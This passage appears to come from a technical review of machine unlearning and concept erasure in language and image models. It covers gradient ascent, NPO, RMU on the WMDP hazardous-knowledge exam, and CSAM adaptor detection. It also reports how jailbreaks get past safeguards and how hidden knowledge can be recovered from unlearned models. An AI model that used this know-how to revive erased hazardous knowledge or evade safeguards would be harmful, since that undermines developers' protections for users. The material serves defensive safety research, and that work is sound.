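Atil and colleagues work on the model's internal activations instead. They find the toxicity direction dᵢ at each of nine layers, spread from early to late, and train the model to reduce

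(h₁ · d₁)² + (h₂ · d₂)² + … + (h₉ · d₉)²

where hᵢ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. If the activation has a component of 3 along the toxicity direction at one layer, that layer adds 9 to the total. It adds nothing once the two are at right angles. A second term keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were.

The study combines its results in a score that multiplies the share of non-toxic output by general knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam and corrected for guessing. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the three other models. The method may also make models worse at moderation and translation, which both depend on recognising toxic text, because it removes the signal that a classifier inside the model uses to do so. MMLU does not test this ability, so the score would not show the loss.

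### A three-part loss for harmful answers

Harmful answers are often perfectly polite, so the training has to target the content of the reply. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued that a developer with few resources should first stop the harmful answers and worry about writing good ones later. Harmful examples are cheap to collect because users report them, while good replies often require paid writers. Their method trains the model to reduce

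ε₁ · L_forget + ε₂ · L_random + ε₃ · L_normal

where each ε sets the weight of one term.

L_forget is the usual prediction error on harmful answers with its sign reversed. Minimizing it amounts to gradient ascent on that error, which makes the harmful answers less likely but does not train the model toward any particular replacement.

L_random is the prediction error on unrelated answers to the same harmful questions. For example, a question about hiding a body might be paired with an answer about the capital of France. The answer is irrelevant but grammatical, so training on it helps keep the model from losing its ability to write sentences as it unlearns the harmful answer.

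L_normal is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on ordinary questions, and it prevents damage to the model's other behavior. Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary examples should have the same format as the harmful ones. If the harmful examples are questions and the ordinary ones are passages from books, the model can learn to respond to every question with nonsense.

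They also found that the loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. After about 200 batches with gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. This is probably because the loss is measured only on the recorded answers, and the model could still write others. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

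Yao and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a model on good answers, then trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The table gives results for OPT-1.3B, a small model, on 200 harmful questions that were not used in training. Variety is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

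| Training | Harmful answers | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 |
| Good answers only | 38% | 0.81 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| L_forget and L_normal | 3% | 0.10 |
| All three terms | 7% | 0.82 |
| All three, with a refusal as the "random" answer | 3% | 0.82 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF, not counting the cost of collecting the good answers that RLHF needs. The table hardly supports Yao and colleagues' further claim that unlearning achieved better alignment, since the model trained with all three terms gave 14 harmful answers and the RLHF model gave 15. The version without random answers did better only because it wrote mostly spaces or repeated characters. On the larger Llama 2, even the full method usually repeated a single character when asked something harmful.

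A blank reply counts as harmless in this test, but someone who asks about suicide needs a reply that points to help. The method in the last row of the table is therefore the most promising. It replaces the unrelated answers with "I can't assist it", which amounts to refusal training with gradient ascent added.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

Gradient ascent reduces log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted text. Because log p has no lowest value, training can always reduce it further, even long after the model has stopped producing the text.

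A single token is enough to show the problem. Suppose the model chooses between an insult with score z and a polite word with a fixed score of 0. Softmax gives the insult the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so a gradient ascent step of size 1 replaces z with z − (1 − p). If z starts at 0, p is 50%. The first step lowers z to −0.5 and p to 37.8%. As p approaches zero, 1 − p approaches 1, so each later step lowers z by nearly a full point even though p can barely fall any further.

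Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, solved this by leaving the refusal out of the DPO loss, so the margin is just −log (p / p₀), with p₀ again the probability before training. Putting this into the DPO formula and multiplying by 2/β gives

NPO loss = (2/β) · log [1 + (p / p₀)^β]

This loss cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as p does. Its slope is the slope of log p multiplied by

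W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the first step matches gradient ascent. With β = 1, W is 0.86 at the second step, which lowers z by 0.86 × 0.622 = 0.54 instead of 0.62. When p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, W is about 0.02 and training has almost stopped.

| Steps | Gradient ascent: z | Gradient ascent: p | NPO: z | NPO: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
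| 1 | −0.50 | 37.8% | −0.50 | 37.8% |
| 2 | −1.12 | 24.6% | −1.04 | 26.2% |
| 10 | −8.64 | 0.02% | −3.32 | 3.5% |
| 100 | −98.6 | about 10⁻⁴³ | −5.95 | 0.26% |

In a real network, the weights that set this score also affect the scores of every other sentence. Lowering this score by almost 100 points therefore changes the others a great deal, while lowering it by 6 points does much less damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the weights move in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. A smaller β brings NPO closer to gradient ascent, so the developer can choose how quickly NPO slows down.

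Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they made Llama 2 unlearn 1% of the authors, gradient ascent worked best at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when to stop. When they unlearned 10%, negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that brought the model close to a retrained one on the forgotten authors while preserving most of its other abilities.

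A drawback of the slowdown is that an unwanted token with a probability of 0.26% will still turn up occasionally. Models trained with NPO also tend to produce fluent sentences with the wrong facts. A retrained model would do the same when asked about invented authors, so this counts as success on the TOFU test. Zhou and colleagues object that people now use language models as sources of information, and that a model should explain what it lacks instead of making something up. A false answer about a drug dose, for example, could be as dangerous as the answer the developer wanted to remove.

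### Unlearning and refusal training on the same harm

Direct comparisons give mixed results. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, recommend measuring separately how a model responds to the harmful material it trained on, to similar material it has not seen, and to everything else. The test on unseen harmful material matters most here, because a model can learn to avoid harmful responses to the training questions but still give them to new ones.

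Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, compared DPO with gradient ascent on four small chatbots that they were adapting for medical use. Alongside the medical training, each method used 40,000 examples from the same family of harmful questions and answers. Gradient ascent did slightly better on plainly worded harmful questions. None of the four models gave harmful answers after gradient ascent, while up to 2.8% of answers were harmful after DPO. They then put the questions into 20 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The table gives the share of harmful answers on one of the two jailbreak sets.

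| Model | Medical training only | DPO | Gradient ascent | SKU | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 7.0% | 0.3% |

DPO beat gradient ascent on all four models, so the perfect scores on plain questions were misleading. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) introduced SKU, which subtracts a harmful direction from the weights, much as Ilharco and colleagues did for toxicity. SKU did better than DPO on the OLMo models but worse on the Llama models. It also harmed performance on medical tasks more. On the largest model, its score for summarising patients' questions was about half the score after medical training alone.

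Sasaki and colleagues propose Exclusive Unlearning, in which the developer specifies what to keep instead of what to remove. The developer trains the model to make its next-token probabilities as even as possible on text it has generated itself, while also training it on medical examples. When the probabilities for a prompt are nearly even, the program returns a fixed refusal. This stops almost every jailbreak because the model has lost nearly everything outside medicine, including much that was harmless. The largest model's average score on medical exams fell from 50.6% to 47.5%. Sasaki and colleagues say the method suits specialised products better than general-purpose chatbots.

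Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found little difference between standard unlearning and standard preference training for toxic language. On the smallest GPT-2, the average toxicity score for prompts with toxic continuations was 0.139 after unlearning with NPO and 0.151 after preference training with DPO. Their own method, REPO, reduced it to 0.096.

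REPO uses pairs of toxic and polite continuations of the same prompt. A small discriminator learns to classify the model's activations at each token as coming from toxic or polite text, while the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. The next-token probabilities depend only on the activations in the last layer, so if these were identical for both continuations, the model would continue a toxic sentence exactly as it would a polite one. A KL penalty limits changes to the model's behaviour on the polite text. The result is encouraging, but the largest model tested had only 2 billion weights. TEA applies a similar method to the text encoder of an image generator.

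Developers can combine erasing knowledge with refusal, as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) does. The template version of Yao and colleagues' loss was an early step in the same direction. For harmful requests to a hosted chatbot, these results give little reason to replace refusal training with gradient ascent.

### Scrambling hazardous knowledge

The case for unlearning is stronger when the knowledge itself is dangerous. A model that lacks the knowledge can do little harm even if someone tricks it into answering. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presents a test for dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it.

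The biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its first release had 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, the writers asked about facts that lead up to it, lie close to it or form one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and reviewers removed those they considered sensitive.

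Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had removed and kept private, both before and after unlearning with an earlier version of their method. Accuracy was similar on the private and public questions each time, which suggests that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. A low score probably means that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is less informative because building a weapon also requires combining many facts in the right order.

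Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes how the model processes text about the hazardous subject. Let h(t) be the model's activation for token t at a chosen layer. RMU trains the model to reduce

average over hazardous text of ‖h_new(t) − c · u‖² + α · average over ordinary text of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

where u is a random direction that stays fixed during training and c is a large number. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 2), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target is then (6, 8), and the forget term starts at 5² + 6² = 61. As training reduces it, the activation grows and loses its connection with the token's meaning, so the later layers can do little with it. The retain term starts at zero and rises if the processing of ordinary text changes.

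Training changes only three layers, which saves memory. Li and colleagues used biology papers and computer code as the hazardous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They did not train on the WMDP questions, so the method had to generalise from text about the subject to the test questions. Guessing scores 25% on all three exams in the table.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
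|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after Yao and colleagues' method | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% |

An unlearning method has to suit what it is meant to remove. Yao and colleagues' method had nearly eliminated harmful answers from small chatbots, but it removed more of Zephyr's general knowledge than its hazardous knowledge. It also lowered the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, while RMU left it at 7.10.

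Lost knowledge alone may not explain RMU's low scores, since even a model that knows no biology can easily beat 31% by picking the longest answers. RMU has probably damaged the model's ability to read questions on these subjects at all. This may make the model safer, since it would also struggle to use a dangerous passage pasted into a prompt, but it makes the exam a poor measure of what knowledge is left in the weights.

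### RMU on newer models

Researchers have proposed many variations on RMU. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which makes the target's size proportional to that of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a purely random direction is unselective, and instead concentrates the change on the features that matter most for the hazardous text.

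Atil and colleagues replace the method's squared distance with 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the activation and its target, so only the direction counts. They also let training adjust α, because the best balance between forgetting and retaining varied widely between models. In their toxicity experiments, the final values of α ranged from 0.41 for Olmo to 78 for Mistral.

They scored the methods with

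[1 − (WMDP − 0.25) / 0.75] × [(MMLU − 0.25) / 0.75]

which multiplies the share of hazardous knowledge removed by the share of general knowledge left. Using only the biology scores above, Zephyr would go from 0.21 to 0.39 after RMU.

| Model | Before | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Atil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
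| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU worked well on Mistral but had almost no effect on the other three models. Zephyr is itself a version of Mistral, so the success of 2024 may be partly due to the choice of model. Better settings might improve the other results. The zeros are more worrying because they mean that a method reduced a model's general knowledge to about the level of guessing, so a method that works on one model can ruin another of the same size.

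Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, is still a standard test case. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* both use it with WMDP. It is far weaker than the models that could give real help with a weapon, so developers of those models would have to repeat the experiments on them.

### The subjects next door

Zephyr's MMLU score fell by only one point because MMLU covers many subjects and RMU left most of them alone, including college biology and computer science. The loss was more serious in introductory virology and computer security, where RMU removed much of what the model knew. A nursing student who asks how vaccines work could get a worse answer because of an edit meant to remove knowledge about weapons.

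Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set for RMU and accepted the damage to the model's knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous material, such as ordinary virology. They had also assembled retain sets from these neighbouring subjects, but RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the hazardous text. Training on closely related text tended to teach the model the hazardous material again.

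They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the added safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. For virology and security, they suggest that a company give the public the unlearned model and let approved researchers use the original. This makes sense for a hosted model, because its owner can check who is using it. A developer who releases open weights has to choose one version for everyone, including both legitimate researchers and people who intend harm.

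## Checking for remaining harm and lost abilities

After editing a model, the developer needs to know how much unwanted output is left and what else the model has lost. For the text-to-image model that should no longer make photorealistic pornography, the developer can test this with three sets of prompts that were not used in training. Forget prompts measure the residual rate, the share of prompts that still produce unwanted output. Ordinary retain prompts, such as the brown horse on a snowy hillside, test general quality. Near misses, such as the man in swimming trunks and the marble statue, test how much the edit has damaged the model's ability to make acceptable images that resemble the unwanted ones.

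The developer should also run every prompt on the original model, because it makes mistakes too. In the experiment on erasing guns, the model drew 87.3% of cameras correctly after UCE, but the original model had managed only 92.5%, so the edit lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, not 13. It also helps to set the passing scores before seeing any results. These checks cover ordinary use, and attempts to bring the erased content back need separate tests.

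### Three hundred clean samples

Suppose the developer generates 300 pictures from unseen forget prompts and none is pornographic. As with any 300 clean samples, the true rate could still be about 1%. More exactly, the 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 300 independent trials would all be clean 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a service receives 10 million similar requests a day, an upper limit of 1% means it could produce up to 100,000 pornographic pictures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower that limit to 100 a day, the developer would need about 300,000 clean samples.

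The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 pictures come from 30 prompts, and the ten pictures from each prompt always turn out alike, the developer effectively has 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%.

It also assumes that users' requests resemble the test prompts. Most requests to a real service are for things like horses and birthday cards, so the rate across all requests should be far lower than the rate on forget prompts. The rate could be higher among users trying to get pornography.

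The judge must also catch every pornographic picture. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.2%.

Finally, the 5% chance of error applies to a single test. A model that produces harmful output 1% of the time will still produce 300 clean samples in about one of every 20 tests. If a developer tries 14 edits that each leave this 1% rate, and plans to release any model that passes, there is about an even chance that at least one will.

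### What the image scores overlook

Many studies of unlearning nudity use NudeNet to count failures, but Kil and colleagues found that it flags people in swimwear and passes images that have degraded into noise.

Kil and colleagues scored the same pictures with NudeNet and with their own four-group judge, and the best safeguard differed between the two. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 42.5% of the pictures made with their steering method and 12.5% of those made with a rival combination, SAFREE and SGF. Their judge found full nudity in 15.4% and 18.6%, respectively. Different definitions of nudity may explain part of this. The judge's instructions put a topless person wearing bottoms in the "partial" group, along with people in swimsuits, and the researchers count that group as a pass. A developer whose rules forbid toplessness would need a stricter pass mark.

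The judge also raises many false alarms. People labelled 328 pictures across eight categories of harm and found 34 full violations. The judge caught 32 of them but also labelled 53 other pictures as full violations, which put the overall rate at 26% instead of the 10% that people found. Because the judge does much better on nudity than on harassment, a developer can correct for such errors only after having people label a sample of the developer's own pictures.

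Picture quality is usually measured with FID. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these features in generated pictures and real photographs. For a single feature that follows a bell curve, the formula is

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) calculation does not include the prompt. If a damaged model drew umbrellas when asked for cameras and cameras when asked for umbrellas, its FID on a balanced set of both prompts would not change.

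The CLIP score measures how well each picture fits its caption, so it would detect that swap. But researchers usually average it over thousands of everyday captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. If one caption in 500 mentions a camera, and the score for those captions falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the average falls by only 0.0002.

In the gun experiment in *Beyond Text Prompts*, Co-Erasing lost more than half the cameras and the paper's own method lost almost none, yet both edited models had a CLIP score of 0.304 on COCO captions. FID was hardly more useful, at 35.9 for Co-Erasing and 35.6 for UCE, which kept most of the cameras.

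### Five methods and 206 concepts

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) compared five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, art styles, company logos and the seven kinds of harmful content in I2P. They requested each concept by name and through descriptions that avoid the name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. They then checked whether the model could still draw unrelated concepts and similar ones, such as a motorbike after erasing bicycles.

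The table gives averages over 79 kinds of object for the four methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE, like UCE, changes the cross-attention weights so that prompting with the target's name produces something else.

| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from a long description | Unrelated objects kept | Similar objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.9 |
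| Concept ablation | 83.5% | 78.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 45.0 |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.8 |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |

MACE would rank far ahead of the others in a test that used only names. With long descriptions, MACE still drew the target nearly three times in ten, while UCE drew it slightly less often and kept more of the similar objects. ESD improved FID by 8 points, but the model lost about a fifth of its ability to draw similar objects, so a developer who relied on FID would have thought the edit harmless.

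Harmful content was harder to erase. When it was requested by name, it appeared in 53% of pictures before any edit and 20% after ESD. For long descriptions, the share fell only from 39% to 29%. ESD also made the model worse at producing safe concepts that look similar, lowering the success rate from 63% to 48%. Whether the reduction in harmful pictures justifies this loss depends on how often users ask for each. Wei and colleagues used NudeNet as one of their detectors for harmful content, so its errors affect these figures.

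Their finding that edited models take 2 to 10 times as long to generate a picture is probably an artefact. UCE only changes the values of existing weights, so the network does the same amount of arithmetic as before, and Kil and colleagues measured no slowdown. The difference more likely comes from the software that ran each model.

### Goldfish, painting styles and people

Over-erasure is easiest to see with a narrow target. *Beyond Text Prompts* describes erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, from a model that originally drew goldfish correctly 98% of the time. That rate fell to 60% after erasure with UCE and to 48% with Co-Erasing. Co-Erasing also reduced the rate for whales from 98% to 60%, although whales have little in common with tench beyond their general shape and living in water.

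The losses were even greater for art styles in Wei and colleagues' tests. After ESD erased one style, prompts for similar styles worked 20% of the time, down from 69%. After MACE, they worked 58% of the time. An artist who asked a company to remove her style would probably not expect the model to lose similar styles as well.

An edit can also affect some groups of people more than others, and an overall average would hide it. Wei and colleagues looked for this by generating pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a person", and comparing them with pictures from prompts that named a group. For gender, their score is

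average of [similarity(neutral picture, male picture) − similarity(neutral picture, female picture)]

A positive score means the model represents a person as more like a man. The original model scored 0.005. After ESD, the score was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what was erased. Most of the other methods had mixed results.

Wei and colleagues write that ESD also worsened ethnic bias, but their own figures indicate the opposite. The corresponding score for White and Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for White and Asian people fell or stayed the same. UCE raised the score for Black people in three of the five domains. All these changes are weak evidence in either direction, because they are tiny and reported without margins of error, and because the similarity of two pictures also depends on things like pose and background.

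The developer would learn more by taking the near misses, varying only the group (for example, "a Japanese woman in a swimsuit" and "a Norwegian woman in a swimsuit"), and having people count how many pictures come out right before and after the edit. Since the model so often produced pornography for the prompt "japanese body", an edit against nudity could easily damage pictures of Japanese people more than pictures of other people. The samples have to be fairly large, because with 100 pictures per group, a difference between 90% and 80% is only just distinguishable from chance.

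### Good scores for nonsense

A method can get an excellent safety score by making the model useless. Kil and colleagues tested safeguards on 60 self-harm prompts and scored the pictures with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. Q16 flagged 82% of the pictures made without a safeguard and 13% of those made with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, the lowest figure for any method. But their own judge rated only 5% of the pictures made at that setting as both relevant and free of a full violation, compared with 43% without a safeguard. The rest were not all noise, since the "irrelevant" group can include coherent pictures of something else.

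Language models can do the same, like the small chatbots that answered harmful questions with strings of spaces. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of unlearning and other defences for language models, guarded against this by measuring the model's prediction error on text it should still handle. The study stopped a run if the error rose above 3, the level at which the model began to write nonsense or repeat single words dozens of times.

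The developer can apply the same idea to the final test by counting an output as a success only if it is harmless, coherent and suited to the prompt. An output suits a forget prompt if it matches the replacement in the specification, such as the same beach with the man in trunks.

### Exams for text models

A toxicity classifier scores the tone of a text, so it will not flag polite instructions for making a poison. To evaluate unlearning of hazardous knowledge, researchers usually use multiple-choice exams, with WMDP for what the model should lose and MMLU for what it should keep. On these exams, RMU did far better with Zephyr-7B than Yao and colleagues' method.

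RMU damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology, but this barely affected its average MMLU score. *ICCU* (2026) describes the exam as having about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, so if a model's accuracy on one subject of average size falls from 80% to 25%, its overall score falls by only about 1 point. Developers should separately report scores on the subjects closest to the unlearning target.

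On WMDP, guessing gives 25%, but that is the wrong target for a model that ought to keep harmless knowledge. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it then guessed on the dangerous questions and did as well as before on the harmless ones, its score would be

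(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

If it knew all the harmless answers, it would score 37%. The same calculation for Zephyr, which scored 44% before RMU, gives 28%, almost exactly its score after RMU. RMU may have removed only the dangerous knowledge, or it may equally have removed some harmless knowledge and left some that was dangerous. The total score is not enough to tell which happened.

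Combining the two exam scores into one number, as Atil and colleagues did, makes this worse. A score of 0.30 could come from a capable model that has lost half its hazardous knowledge (0.5 × 0.6) or from a nearly useless one that has lost all of it (1.0 × 0.3). Their formula also counts 25% on WMDP as complete removal, so a method scores higher if it destroys the harmless answers too.

Some tests let the model answer freely and then score the wording. MUSE, a benchmark built on Harry Potter books and BBC news, uses ROUGE-L, according to *Distinguishable Deletion*. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "the toxin is stable in heat". The reply "the toxin is not stable in heat" contains all six words in order and scores 0.92, although it means the opposite. The reply "heating leaves it intact" is correct and scores 0.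 A model that has learned to paraphrase could therefore appear to have forgotten the material.

Tests of text models also need near misses, which are questions about topics close to the removed one. *CAP* (2026) reports that RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten 200 famous people, has 13,131 questions about those people and 11,379 about closely related knowledge. A developer who removes knowledge about biological weapons could similarly test the model on vaccines, food poisoning and hospital hygiene.

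### Testing for images that nobody may generate

None of these image tests can be used for child sexual abuse material, because they all begin by generating pictures, and in the United States and several other places even attempting to generate such material is illegal, whatever the purpose. The need for a test is growing quickly. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025.

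Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way to test part of the problem. They examined LoRA adaptors, small files of weight changes that a user adds to an open-weight model to specialise it in a subject or style. Offenders make and trade adaptors for abuse images. The method, Gaussian probing, works in four steps:

1. Load the adaptor into the model it was made for.
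2. Feed the model random noise without a written prompt, run the noise-removal steps, and record the activations in chosen layers. The program never turns the result into a picture.
3. Average the recordings over the steps and over many samples of noise.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier trained on adaptors whose purpose is already known.

The researchers did not possess the abuse adaptors, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The classifier learned to separate abuse adaptors from harmless ones and from ones for adult pornography. In tests on adaptors left out of its training, it detected all 18 abuse adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for the larger SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.

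These samples are small, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean pictures, catching 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 85%, and catching 74 out of 74 with a rate as low as 96%. The classifier also wrongly flagged up to 4.2% of harmless adaptors, depending on the model. At that rate, a website that screened 100,000 harmless adaptors and 100 abuse adaptors would have to sort through about 4,200 false alarms. Some of the flagged adult adaptors may not have been false alarms, because their makers could have trained them partly on abuse images.

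Classifying adaptors directly from their weights would be simpler, but a classifier can learn to rely on the size of the changes instead of what they do. On the sharing site CivitAI, pornographic adaptors tend to be larger and to make bigger changes than harmless ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled the changes in each layer to a standard size, as an uploader might to hide an adaptor's purpose. They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen pornographic adaptor above a randomly chosen harmless one. After rescaling, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for a classifier that used the raw weights, but rose from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gaussian probing.

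WebWire's July 2026 press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports "100 percent accuracy" and describes the method as a way to determine whether a model can produce abuse material. In the paper, the 100% is recall, the share of abuse adaptors caught, which doesn't account for false alarms. The paper also addresses a narrower question, whether somebody trained an adaptor directly on such material. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading their results as near-perfect detection in practice.

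A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute does without running the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, avoid the problem of size by using only the direction of an adaptor's strongest change. In the simplest case, an adaptor changes a weight matrix by

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

where a is the cue that triggers the change, w is the direction that it adds to the model's activations, and γ is its strength. With w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and γ = 2, the matrix ΔW has the rows (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0). Its only non-zero column, (1.2, 1.6), points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is w. If an uploader halves every number, the column becomes shorter and its direction stays the same. For a real adaptor, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the strongest such direction in each layer.

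Africa and colleagues tested this on harmless adaptors trained on artificial faces of children, youths and adults. The AUROC for telling the age groups apart was 0.993 (0.5 would be chance), compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. When they trained adaptors to reveal the age only after a secret trigger word, the AUROC was still 0.96 for children. The method gave no confident age label to any of 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. They did not test whether it can recognise the combination of children and sexual content, which matters because an adaptor for children's portraits is legal. They also found two ways of evading the method that worked moderately well, and kept the details private.

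Both methods examine what somebody has added to a model. A developer who has unlearned something from the model itself has no adaptor to inspect, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that case for future work. The developer can legally measure how much adult sexual content remains by using prompts about adults. If very little remains, the model has less to combine with its pictures of children. The developer could also try the edit on a harmless pair of concepts first, by erasing hats and then checking whether the model can still put a hat on a dog.

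## Testing whether unlearned content can return

A model can pass all of these tests and still hold the unwanted content in its weights, because the tests cover only the prompts the developer tried. Suppose a language model chooses between a dangerous answer with score z and a harmless one with score 0, as in the earlier example with the insult. Before unlearning, z is 4 and the dangerous answer has a probability of 98%. Unlearning subtracts 10 from z when the prompt contains the usual words for the subject, which lowers it to −6, but leaves z at 4 for other wordings. A second model, which never learned the answer, has a score of −6 for every wording.

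| Probability of the dangerous answer | Unlearned model | Model that never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's test prompts | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| A different wording, which avoids the block | 98% | 0.25% |
| Test prompts with a hint that adds 8 to the score | 88% | 88% |
| Test prompts after later training halves the block | 27% | 0.25% |

The two models perform identically on the developer's prompts. The other rows show that unlearned content can return through different wording, information supplied in the prompt, or later changes to the model. The hint raises both scores equally, so a developer who gets the answer by using it learns nothing about what the weights held, but the answer is just as dangerous.

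### Right answers behind a low exam score

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models from which other researchers had tried to remove the cybersecurity facts in WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

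In the methods that did best on the ordinary exam, cybersecurity text seemed to set off a disturbance in the model's internal processing, much like the block in the example. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, seemed to let the model compute the answer and then suppress it just before the output. For two methods, cancelling a single shift in the internal activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an earlier analysis, similarly found that most of RMU's effect came from "junk" in the activations, and that clearing it restored much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

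*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether models that had unlearned hazardous biology by six methods had merely learned to refuse. It could isolate a clean internal direction for refusal in only one of them.

凤凰网 also describes a stricter test from 2024. Researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied them, so they must have come from the weights. Any model can relearn facts it is taught again, so a relearning test is informative only if it rules out this explanation, as this one did, or compares the edited model with one that never had the content.

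### Two invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, measured how much comes back through wording alone. The researchers work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Their paper dates from August 2026, and Microsoft Research presented it to a wider audience on 30 November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

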